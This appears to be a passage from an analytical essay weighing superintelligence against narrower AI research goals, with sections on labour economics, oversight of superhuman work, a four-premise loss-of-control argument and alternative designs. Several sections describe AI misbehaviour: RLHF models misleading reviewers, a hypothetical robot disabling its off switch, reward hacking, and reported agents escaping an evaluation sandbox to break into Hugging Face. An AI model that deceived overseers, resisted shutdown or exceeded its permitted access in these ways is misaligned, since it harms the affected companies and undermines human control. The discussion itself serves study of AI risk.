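Blili-Hamelin and colleagues hold that any definition of intelligence assumes some abilities are more desirable than others. They use the term "presuming value-neutrality" for treating a choice about values as a purely technical one. One of their examples is Legg and Hutter's universal measure, which was meant to rank every agent without reference to anyone's interests. The measure's dependence on a reference machine supports their view, since the mathematics does not determine which machine to use.

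In a goal lottery, luck or incentives decide which goals researchers adopt. In the 1980s the AI industry invested in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, and neglected neural networks. Neural networks recovered in the 2010s partly because chips that do many calculations in parallel happened to suit them. If nearly everyone now pursues one goal, the field could be making a similar mistake.

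Developers build up generality debt when they use a system's flexibility as a reason to put off deciding what it is for. An engineer can test a lift with the heaviest load it will carry, but a product that is supposed to work in any situation has no normal operating conditions to test. The schools and hospitals that buy it have to find out for themselves where it fails.

Normalized exclusion is the habit of leaving affected people and other disciplines out of decisions about research. In 2015 Google's photo app labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Google blocked the label, and eight years later the app still could not find pictures of gorillas. A more varied group of testers might have caught the error before release. The app was a narrow product, so the pursuit of AGI did not cause the error. But a system meant to do almost everything for almost everyone would need knowledge from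 many more people, and only a few rich companies can afford to build one.

A defender of the goal can reply that it has worked well enough. OpenAI has pursued AGI under a loose definition since 2015, and in that time general-purpose systems have gone from struggling to write a coherent paragraph to solving research-level mathematics problems, so vagueness evidently did not prevent progress. But the gains also coincided with cheaper computing and much more spending, so they don't show that the goal caused them. Engineers also trained models on measurable tasks, such as predicting the next word or passing programming tests, and never worked on "AGI" directly.

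This partly supports each side. The critics are right that specific targets account for much of the progress, but a vague ambition does less harm if the people who hold it also set specific targets. Spreading computing power more evenly among many goals, as the critics propose, could also have kept researchers from learning what very large models can do, since they learned this only because some companies concentrated enough chips to train them. Even so, the reply shows only that the goal is compatible with building capable systems, not that these are the systems people most need.

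Another reply is to define AGI better. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed levels of AGI, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that such work reduces some problems and that they cannot rule out a satisfactory definition. They still object that one unifying goal crowds out others and that the term now attracts hype however carefully researchers define it. If the field needs an overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, though that goal is almost as vague.

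### The Turing Trap

In 1950 Turing proposed that a machine would count as intelligent if its answers in conversation were indistinguishable from a person's. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that too many researchers and companies have since tried to build machines that imitate people instead of machines that help people do new things. He calls the first approach automation and the second augmentation. Both can raise output, but they affect workers' bargaining power differently.

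Suppose that a workshop owner and a worker together earn $100 an hour and that neither could earn anything alone. If they split the gain from working together equally, the worker gets $50. Now the owner buys a machine that earns $90 an hour by itself. The worker adds only $10 to that and gets $5. If the owner instead buys a tool that raises their joint earnings to $200 but is useless without the worker, the worker gets $100. (These figures ignore the cost of the equipment.)

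In the trap Brynjolfsson describes, people who lose their economic power may also lose the political power to get it back. A government could tax the owners of the machines and give everyone an income, but he thinks the recipients would struggle to stop the owners from changing the arrangement later. Pensioners defend their pensions successfully even though they no longer produce anything for employers, partly because they vote, but also because most working people have parents on pensions and expect to need one themselves. The owners of an automated economy might have no such reason to support everyone else.

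Brynjolfsson also thinks automation alone would produce less value. If an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, pots and horse-drawn carts, but much worse health and a much lower standard of living than we have. Most of the improvement since then has come from goods and services that did not exist then.

He objects to machines that outperform people at every task, because they could replace people at all of them. He accepts narrower superhuman abilities, such as seeing X-rays or searching billions of web pages, which make the people who use them more productive.

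Economists' standard answer to that worry is comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still employs him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend in court. In the same way, people could find work in a world of superior machines as long as the machines' time was scarce. But suppose a machine that can do the assistant's job costs $1 an hour to run, and the lawyer can have as many as she likes. She will then pay the assistant little more than $1 an hour for the same work. Comparative advantage may therefore leave people with useful work without guaranteeing them a wage they can live on.

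*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that the distinction is vague and poorly tested. Brynjolfsson's example of augmentation is Amazon, which reinvented the bookshop instead of putting robots behind the tills. The paper asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power, and whether the machines in its warehouses extend what the workers do or the reverse. This is a good objection, because the worker in the workshop gets $100 only if the owner can't easily hire somebody else. An employer who needs people, but no particular person, can pay them badly however useful they are. Augmentation therefore gives workers a chance of a larger share, but whether they get it also depends on competition, unions and law.

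### Employment so far

Brynjolfsson has since looked for effects of AI in American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month and found no widespread job losses. Young workers were an exception. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. In the other three fifths it rose by about 10%. Relative to those less exposed occupations, employment in the exposed ones was therefore

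0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81,

or 19% lower than if it had kept pace. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

To test Brynjolfsson's distinction, the three economists used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the model, but not in the same way where they mostly use it to help with their own work. This fits the theory, but the change has appeared in employment and not in base pay, which one would also expect to fall if employers had more bargaining power. Pay records may miss part of the effect because they leave out people who were not hired.

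Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline. Some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment diverged by about 18 percentage points between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed. The gap falls to about 9 points once the economists account for how many workers in each occupation went to college. That could mean that something else is hurting graduates, or that AI hurts them because it is good at what colleges teach.

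Google economists blamed interest rates, Fortune (2026) reports. Higher rates make companies more cautious about hiring, and rates rose sharply in 2022. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and accounting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the result.

Remote work is a more serious rival explanation for the decline in junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Exposure to AI is associated with a decline in junior hiring, but the association shrinks sharply, and is often indistinguishable from zero, once they account for remote work. Remote work may reduce junior hiring because managers find it hard to train beginners they seldom meet. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the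 way for AI* adds that the share of junior hires started to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

That timing is evidence against blaming AI for the whole decline. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the 18-point divergence shrank only to 15 points. The two teams also measure different outcomes, since one tracks how many people have jobs and the other tracks who gets hired. The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because many jobs that people can do from home consist of producing the kind of text and code that AI can produce.

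Other American studies have found less evidence of harm from AI. According to Temple University (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earn less, but found no consistent harm from exposure to AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) reports that graduates' unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. This is consistent with a fall in employment in exposed occupations if enough graduates took other jobs or went back to studying.

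Evidence from elsewhere also conflicts. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that, according to Germany's ifo Institute, full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations has fallen by 14% since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. The EU agency Eurofound, which studied 27 countries, did not find that AI had hit young people disproportionately. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that in Canada the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily replace. If AI were the main cause, the rate should have fallen more in the jobs that AI could more easily replace.

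The Turing Trap may have begun to affect beginners in some occupations, but nobody has established this. Even a clear finding of no effect would be weak evidence about superintelligence, because present systems cannot do most jobs from start to finish.

### Checking work that people could not do

A machine much more intelligent than its overseers will produce work they could not have produced themselves. This need not be a problem, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 and confirm that the answer is correct.

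Mathematics is the best case for checking work that people can't understand, because a program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof. People still have to make sure that the theorem matches what they meant. The same is true when engineers use formal proof for software. If they require only that a lift controller provably never moves the lift with its doors open, a controller that never moves the lift at all meets the requirement.

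No program can check a plan to reorganise a health service. Overseers can try to follow the machine's reasoning, but this gets harder the more the machine knows that they don't. They can also wait for the results, but those may take years to appear, and the plan may be only one of their causes. A new drug is easier to check, because a clinical trial can test it even if nobody understands how the machine found it, but a trial takes longer than an automated check.

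Better systems should make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. Suppose one system makes a serious mistake in 10% of its plans, and reviewers miss a tenth of those. A better system makes serious mistakes in only 2% of its plans, but they are subtle and reviewers miss half of them. In both cases, reviewers approve a seriously flawed plan 1% of the time. Greater ability makes people safer only if mistakes become rarer faster than they become harder to find.

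Training can make this worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports that models trained on human approval became better at convincing people that their answers were right without becoming better at the tasks. Reviewers had only a few minutes for each answer and might have done better with more time, but overseers of a superhuman system would also be short of time.

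One proposed remedy is to use AI systems to check one another. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read. With no help, people were right about 60% of the time. After two language models with access to the story argued for opposite answers, they were right 88% of the time. This is encouraging, but the models could quote from a story that contained the right answer, and no such text exists for questions like whether a new economic policy will work.

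People also rely on surgeons and pilots whose decisions they can't judge. They can do so because surgeons and pilots perform similar tasks many times and their failures are usually visible. A long record could likewise justify trust in a machine, at least on tasks like those in the record. Such a record is less useful for decisions that people make only once, or if the machine behaves well only during tests. A developer could therefore accept superhuman ability in fields with reliable checks and still have good reason not to want it everywhere.

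### The loss-of-control argument

The most serious objection to the superiority goal is that people might lose control of what they build. The argument has four premises:

1. Companies will build machines that surpass people at planning, persuasion and technical work, and will let them pursue goals with little supervision.
2. Nobody can yet ensure that such a machine has the goals its developers intend, so at least one will probably have goals that conflict with human interests.
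3. For almost any goal, a machine is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, acquires resources and stops people from interfering.
4. A machine with these abilities will act on this and succeed.

If all four premises hold, people will probably lose control of at least one machine. Amadori and colleagues note that this could happen suddenly, when a machine that had seemed cooperative seizes power, or gradually, as machines replace people in business and government. To conclude that humans would go extinct, one must also assume that the machine would use its power in ways people could not survive.

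Doubts about whether minds can be ranked overall do not refute the argument, because it does not depend on a single scale of intelligence or on machines outperforming people at every task. A machine that was much better than people at planning, persuading and writing software would be dangerous even if it was bad at telling jokes and could not comfort a child.

They do not establish it either. People who hold the dominance doctrine reject the second premise, since they expect the builders of superintelligence to have the technical means to control it. The fourth premise depends on what intelligence can achieve without an army, factories or public trust. People could also make the first premise false by building highly capable machines for narrower purposes or keeping them under close supervision.

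### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He thinks people who expect intelligent machines to seek dominance are wrongly generalizing from humans. Humans are intelligent, and some want to dominate others, but both traits come from natural selection, in which our ancestors competed for food, mates and status. Engineers design machines for other purposes.

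Bostrom agrees with that sentence. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This implies that a superintelligence need not want power for its own sake, but also that it need not care about people. Bostrom and others answer Pinker by pointing to instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee cannot do so if it is switched off. Suppose the robot has a 95% chance of bringing the coffee if nobody can switch it off and an 80% chance if somebody can. If it simply picks the plan most likely to succeed, it will disable the switch, even if it does not value survival or power for its own sake.

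The reply depends on that "if". A robot that gives enough weight to obeying its owner would leave the switch alone and accept the lower chance. The third premise is therefore about what would help a machine, and concluding that the machine would do it requires a further assumption about how it chooses. Pinker adds that people clever enough to build such a machine would surely test it before giving it power. They probably would, but the checking problem would apply to their tests, especially if the machine could tell when it was being tested.

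In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) agrees with Pinker that AI has no drive to dominate, but for partly different reasons. Living things have to keep feeding and repairing themselves, and natural selection removed those that failed to. Language models don't have to do anything to keep existing, and they get their goals from their users. This much resembles Pinker's view, but Heylighen also rejects the orthogonality thesis for language models, because they learn human values from the same texts that teach them facts. Bostrom imagined a machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Heylighen replies that a language model asked to plan a paperclip factory would not suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in human writing makes that a plausible next step.

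Heylighen also argues that a machine devoted to a single goal would be overwhelmed by possibilities. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider earthquakes, termites, rust, software bugs and endless other threats. He compares this to chess, in which a player with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would face 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, sequences. But chess programs beat every human while examining only a tiny fraction of these sequences, and a machine likewise does not need a complete list of obstacles to notice that somebody is about to switch it off.

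Heylighen's argument about learned values is better, and it may explain why chatbots are usually decent in ordinary conversation. It applies less well to models trained by reinforcement learning as well as text prediction, because reinforcement learning can favour steps that no human author would have recommended. Heylighen himself describes reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole that earns the reward without doing what its designer wanted.

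An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about present systems. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and judged that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Pinker and Heylighen would expect the agents to have no wish to dominate anyone, and nothing in this finding suggests that they did. But the agents broke into another company's systems because it seemed useful for their task, which is the kind of behaviour the third premise is about.

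The incident is weaker evidence about a takeover. The evaluation was about hacking, so the agents were already looking for ways to break into computers, and nobody has shown that they wanted lasting power. The agents were far from surpassing people at everything, which shows that controls can fail long before machines are superior. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended, and by then Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

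## Other goals that could serve the same ends

People could build systems to develop new medicines or cheap energy without first building a machine that outperforms humans at everything. Researchers and companies have proposed several alternative goals, most of which keep some form of superhuman ability but limit how broad it is or how freely a machine can act on it.

### Specialised systems

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a complicated shape, and biologists can spend years measuring the shape of one protein. In 2020 DeepMind entered its AI system AlphaFold in a contest to predict shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and scientists consider a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement. No person can predict shapes this accurately by studying the chain. Two of AlphaFold's developers,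 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting protein shapes, a task scientists care about, and can do almost nothing else. It can't decide which protein matters in a disease, and a protein's shape doesn't show whether a drug will be safe. It also makes no plans, so the argument about losing control of machines that pursue goals doesn't apply to it. But people can misuse a specialised system. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported changing a drug-design program to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

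A common objection to specialisation is that general models have overtaken specialised ones in several fields. In 2024 DeepMind tried two specialised systems on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. They scored 28 points out of 42, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini read the problems in English and scored 35 within the contest's time limit. In medicine, Google gave its model Med-PaLM 2 extra medical training, and it scored 86.5% on a set of American exam questions. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft then got 90.2% from GPT-4, a general model, just by improving how they put the questions to it.

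These results show that breadth can help, probably because skills a model learns on one kind of problem transfer to others. But Gemini earned its gold-medal score while remaining worse than people at many other tasks, so the results don't show that a model has to outperform people at everything. Specialised programs are also still the best at some tasks, such as chess, and a general model that needs a protein's shape can run AlphaFold.

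### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, who deny that human intelligence is general, use AlphaFold to argue for a goal they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do and to perform useful tasks they can't. They measure SAI by how fast the system learns new tasks. They think this speed is easier to assess than whether a system meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which would require tests on an ever-growing list of jobs.

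Their case for specialisation rests partly on negative transfer, which happens when tasks compete for a model's limited capacity and training on one makes it worse at another. They doubt that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry could beat a specialist at either. But they make an exception for a system that specialises internally, for example by sending each query to a different part of its network, as many large language models already do. The exception is reasonable, but it leaves builders of general models little to disagree with, because a buyer who gets one system that does everything doesn't care how it is divided inside.

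The success of general models also seems to support what the AI researcher Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson, that methods which make good use of computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but think the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

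SAI does away with the single scale of intelligence but keeps superiority to humans as a goal. A system that can learn to exceed humans at any task could exceed them at every task, though perhaps not all at once. Its owner could also make 1,000 copies and train each for a different job. No single copy would be better than people at everything, but the copies together might be, and the worries about jobs and control would apply to them as a group.

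Measuring the speed of learning doesn't solve the weighting problem either, because one system may learn chemistry faster while another learns law faster. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the goal to tasks with "utility" but leave others to define it.

### People and machines together

Another goal is to build systems that make people better at their work, which Brynjolfsson recommends as a way out of the Turing Trap. This gives up the savings from replacing people but keeps them useful and able to notice mistakes. Whether people and machines together also do better work is an empirical question.

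In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better.

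It is easy to see how a person can make a better machine worse. Suppose an AI diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and a doctor 70%. If the doctor overrules the AI in a fifth of cases, chosen at random, the pair is right

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%

of the time. The doctor helps only by overruling it mainly when it is wrong, and people are often bad at telling when that is. This is a problem for the goal of complementing people, because as AI improves, more tasks will be ones at which it is better alone.

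The pooled experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most involved choosing between given options. Combinations did relatively better at creating things, such as text, but few experiments involved such tasks. In a trial published later in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues found the same difficulty with a newer model when they gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

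A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in more than 105,000 women had better results because it divided the work differently. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the trial, an AI system rated the risk of each scan, and most low-risk scans then went to only one radiologist. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and needed 44% fewer readings. According to the final results, published in 2026, women screened this way also had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, though chance could explain that difference. The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it shows that screening with AI can improve on two radiologists but not that the remaining radiologist is necessary.

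OpenAI's agents still often need human help with AI research tasks that last several hours. This is a reason to build AI that works in teams with people now, but it could disappear within a few years.

### Systems that answer but do not act

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different restriction in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own and take no actions. This would limit its independence but not its intelligence, so it could still understand more than people do.

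The design has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data and estimates how likely each is. The other answers questions by averaging over those theories instead of trusting the likeliest one. Suppose somebody asks whether releasing a modified microbe would cause serious harm. A theory with a 90% probability puts the risk at 0.1%, and a rival theory with a 10% probability puts it at 20%. The answer is

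0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%.

A system that used only the more likely theory would have rated the release 20 times safer. Bengio and colleagues also want to use a system that weighs competing theories as a guardrail, blocking another AI's action whenever the estimated risk exceeds a set limit.

They presented a research plan, not a working system. Nobody knows whether a very capable model can learn to give honest probabilities without also acquiring goals during training, or whether answering realistic questions would take too much computation. A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal and having a simple program carry out each answer.

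The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would have strong reasons to turn tool AIs into agents. A tool that waits for a person to approve each step is slower than an agent, so companies that use agents will outcompete those that don't. Agents can also learn better, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. Suppose a chemical starts to kill cells at one of 1,024 possible doses. A system that chooses each test based on the last result can halve the range each time and find that dose in ten tests. A system that receives results for doses in random order needs about 680 tests on average.

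The example supports his point about learning better than his point about independence. A Scientist AI could recommend each of the ten tests and a technician could carry them out, so the laboratory would lose little time. Having a person carry out each step would waste much more time in programming, where an agent may take thousands of steps in an afternoon. As Gwern expected, developers have mostly moved from chatbots that answer questions to agents that work for hours. But governments sometimes resist the pressure to automate. Airliners can cruise and even land automatically, and airlines would save money with one pilot, yet regulators still require two.

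### Limits on control and knowledge

Luuk, who works on machine learning at the drug company Pfizer, would also let machines be highly intelligent. He would limit what they can do and what dangerous knowledge they can reach. He represents the effect an agent can have as

I × K × C + K × C + C,

where I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions that the agent is able and permitted to take. Each runs from 0 to 1. The middle term stands for following known procedures, which takes little intelligence, and the last for the harm that anyone with enough power can do, as some very ordinary dictators have shown.

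With I = 1, K = 0.5 and C = 0.2, the total is 0.4. Halving intelligence lowers it to 0.35, while halving control lowers it to 0.2. Halving control would have the larger effect with any numbers, because C multiplies every term and I appears in only one. The formula therefore expresses Luuk's view more than it supports it. It also leaves out how intelligence can increase control, for example when an agent finds a way out of its sandbox.

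In Luuk's simulations, compulsory delays shrink a superintelligent agent's speed advantage. Suppose an ordinary agent needs 90 hours for a task and a superintelligent one needs 10. If both must also wait 20 hours for approvals, they take 110 and 30 hours, and the superintelligent agent's advantage falls from nine times to less than four. In the simulation of a purely digital field, approvals reduced the advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8. The superintelligent agent is still faster, though, and a delay makes people safer only if somebody uses it to check what the agent is doing.

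Some experimental evidence supports limiting what models know. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model still lacked this knowledge after they trained it on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats, and its other abilities did not suffer. However, it could still use dangerous information it was given, so an agent that can search the web would also need limits on what it can find.

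Luuk argues that limiting intelligence instead would fail. If an AI improves itself quickly, nobody can make it less intelligent in time, and if it improves slowly, there is time for limits on control and knowledge to work. This is a good argument against restraining a system that is already running, but a weaker one against deciding not to train it, because that decision, like limits on control, has to be made in advance. He also grants that if every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence would find, limiting its control is futile and people would have to rely on its goals. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, so developers have not yet shown that they can enforce such limits even on present systems.

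### What Microsoft and Meta have changed

Some companies have kept the word "superintelligence" but qualified it. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, describes Microsoft's aim as systems that solve particular problems, work mostly within one field and have limited autonomy. He contrasts this with a machine "designed to beat all humans at all tasks". He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people would contain a system that keeps getting smarter than they are. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* reports that on a podcast he called a superintelligence that improves itself and sets its own goals the "anti-goal".

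His main example is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. The doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or the internet, so the comparison favours the system. It is also a weak example of a specialised system, because most of this "medical superintelligence" came from a general model. In Microsoft's original study, MAI-DxO coordinated OpenAI's o3, which could also write software and solved 79% of the cases by itself.

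The company's later work also suggests a general approach. Fortune (2025) reported that, until late 2025, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI by itself and limited the size of the models it could train. Microsoft announced humanist superintelligence once it was free to build larger ones. TechRadar's *‘We need an AI that places humanity first’* describes seven models that Microsoft launched in 2026, including specialised ones for transcription and images. Another was a reasoning model, which Microsoft AI advertises for "complex problems" rather than for a single field. At the same event, Suleyman said he expected the computing power behind leading models to grow a thousandfold within a few years. Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) reports that Ali Farhadi, who leads the superintelligence team, wants Microsoft to build its own frontier models and tune them for specific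 industries. This plan starts with a general model and specialises it afterwards, whereas AlphaFold's developers built it for one task from the start.

In his essay, Suleyman also promises to support human roles instead of taking them away. Three months later he predicted that AI would fully automate most tasks of lawyers, accountants and project managers within 12 to 18 months, as Outlook Business' *Microsoft May Launch Its Own AI Model This Year* reports. He did not strictly contradict himself, because he was making a prediction and not setting a goal, but Microsoft sells software to the offices he was talking about. The restrictions on autonomy would be a real difference if outsiders could check them. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for the company's models, which could eventually give outsiders something to check.

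Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wants everyone to have a superintelligence that helps with their own goals. In *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), he contrasts this plan with those of people who want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output". In a longer letter, *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), he predicts that superintelligence will contribute more through invention than through automation. He also argues that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but that justice would improve if everybody had one.

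Sharing access more widely could prevent some abuses of power, but it doesn't make the system less superior to people. It doesn't prevent automation either, because an agent that helps someone run a business can do the work of the accountant they would have hired. Zuckerberg expects smaller companies but more of them, and more employment overall. He may be right, but calling the agent personal doesn't ensure it. The agent would also have a lot of information about its user, and PPC Land points out that the letter never mentions advertising, which brings in most of Meta's revenue.

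In the letter, Zuckerberg writes that a laboratory will fall behind unless it lets its AI direct substantial computing power towards improving itself. He worries that such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same computing power. With 1% of the world's computing power, it would then have slightly more intelligence than the other 99% could provide. His solution is for companies to give most of their computing power to people's own goals. But if a company gave people 80% and the self-improving system 20%, and only the system became 100 times as efficient, the system would exceed the people's share by 2,000 to 80. Giving people the larger share therefore protects them only if the company quickly passes the improvements on to people's agents.

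*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) notes that the letter came days after a Meta model hacked another company. TheWrap reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has since written that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times as capable as they are in every field. Meta and Microsoft have both changed how they want people to use superintelligence, and Microsoft may also restrict how freely the superintelligence acts. Neither company has given up training the most capable general models it can.

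### Tuberculosis under each goal

Tuberculosis is a useful test of these goals because it needs both discoveries and better use of existing ones. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that it made 10.7 million people ill in 2024 and killed 1.23 million. Drugs can cure most patients, but the usual treatment takes six months, some strains resist the main drugs, and the only licensed vaccine protects adults poorly. A laboratory that wanted to end the disease might build very different things:

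| Goal | What the laboratory would build | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised systems | One program to find molecules that kill the bacterium, another to read chest X-rays | Choose the tasks and connect the results |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | A system that quickly learns each of these tasks, and any new one, to a superhuman level | Decide which tasks matter |
| Human-AI teams | Tools that handle clear cases and pass doubtful ones to a specialist | Make the difficult judgements |
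| Scientist AI | A model that estimates why some bacteria survive treatment and which experiment would settle it | Run the experiments and act on the results |
| Limits on control and knowledge | A general agent that needs approval to order materials and has no access to research on making germs more contagious | Approve or refuse its requests |
| Superiority | A machine that outperforms people at everything, which then plans the whole campaign | Decide whether to trust the plan |

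Specialised systems have already had some success. In 2020 researchers at MIT trained a program on how about 2,300 molecules affect the bacterium *E. coli*. The program picked out a failed diabetes drug, which the researchers named halicin. Halicin also killed tuberculosis bacteria in the laboratory, but it has still not become an approved treatment, so finding the molecule was only a small part of the work. Since 2021 the WHO has recommended software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. The software may save lives sooner, because about 2.4 million of the people who fell ill with tuberculosis in 2024 were missing from official counts, and many of them were probably never diagnosed.

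The case for superiority depends on how long it takes to build the machine. Suppose specialised tools would produce a much better treatment in eight years, and a superintelligence, once built, would need three. If laboratories take five years to build the superintelligence, both routes produce the treatment at the same time, but if they take two, the superintelligence produces it three years sooner. A comparison based on one disease understates the benefits of a superintelligence, which could also work on hundreds of others. It also understates the dangers, because a superintelligence could take over a government and a faulty X-ray program couldn't.

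Alzheimer's disease is a harder test for the narrower goals. Alois Alzheimer described it in 1906, and researchers still disagree about what causes it. Lecanemab, one of the best drugs so far, slowed patients' decline by only 27% over 18 months. The explanation may involve genetics, immunology and blood vessels in a combination that no human team could work out, even with good tools for each part. In that case a laboratory would need a machine that surpassed every team at biology as a whole. The laboratory would also need data on how brains change over the decades before symptoms appear, which intelligence alone cannot supply.

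Even then, the laboratory would have no use for a machine that surpassed people at persuasion or hacking, but it might get one anyway. As developers have made general models larger, the models' abilities have tended to improve together. A model that can read the whole biology literature and write software to analyse it already has many of the skills it needs to break into a computer. Developers can withhold some knowledge from a model and restrict what it may do, but nobody has yet shown how to make a general model that excels at biology and is reliably mediocre at everything dangerous.
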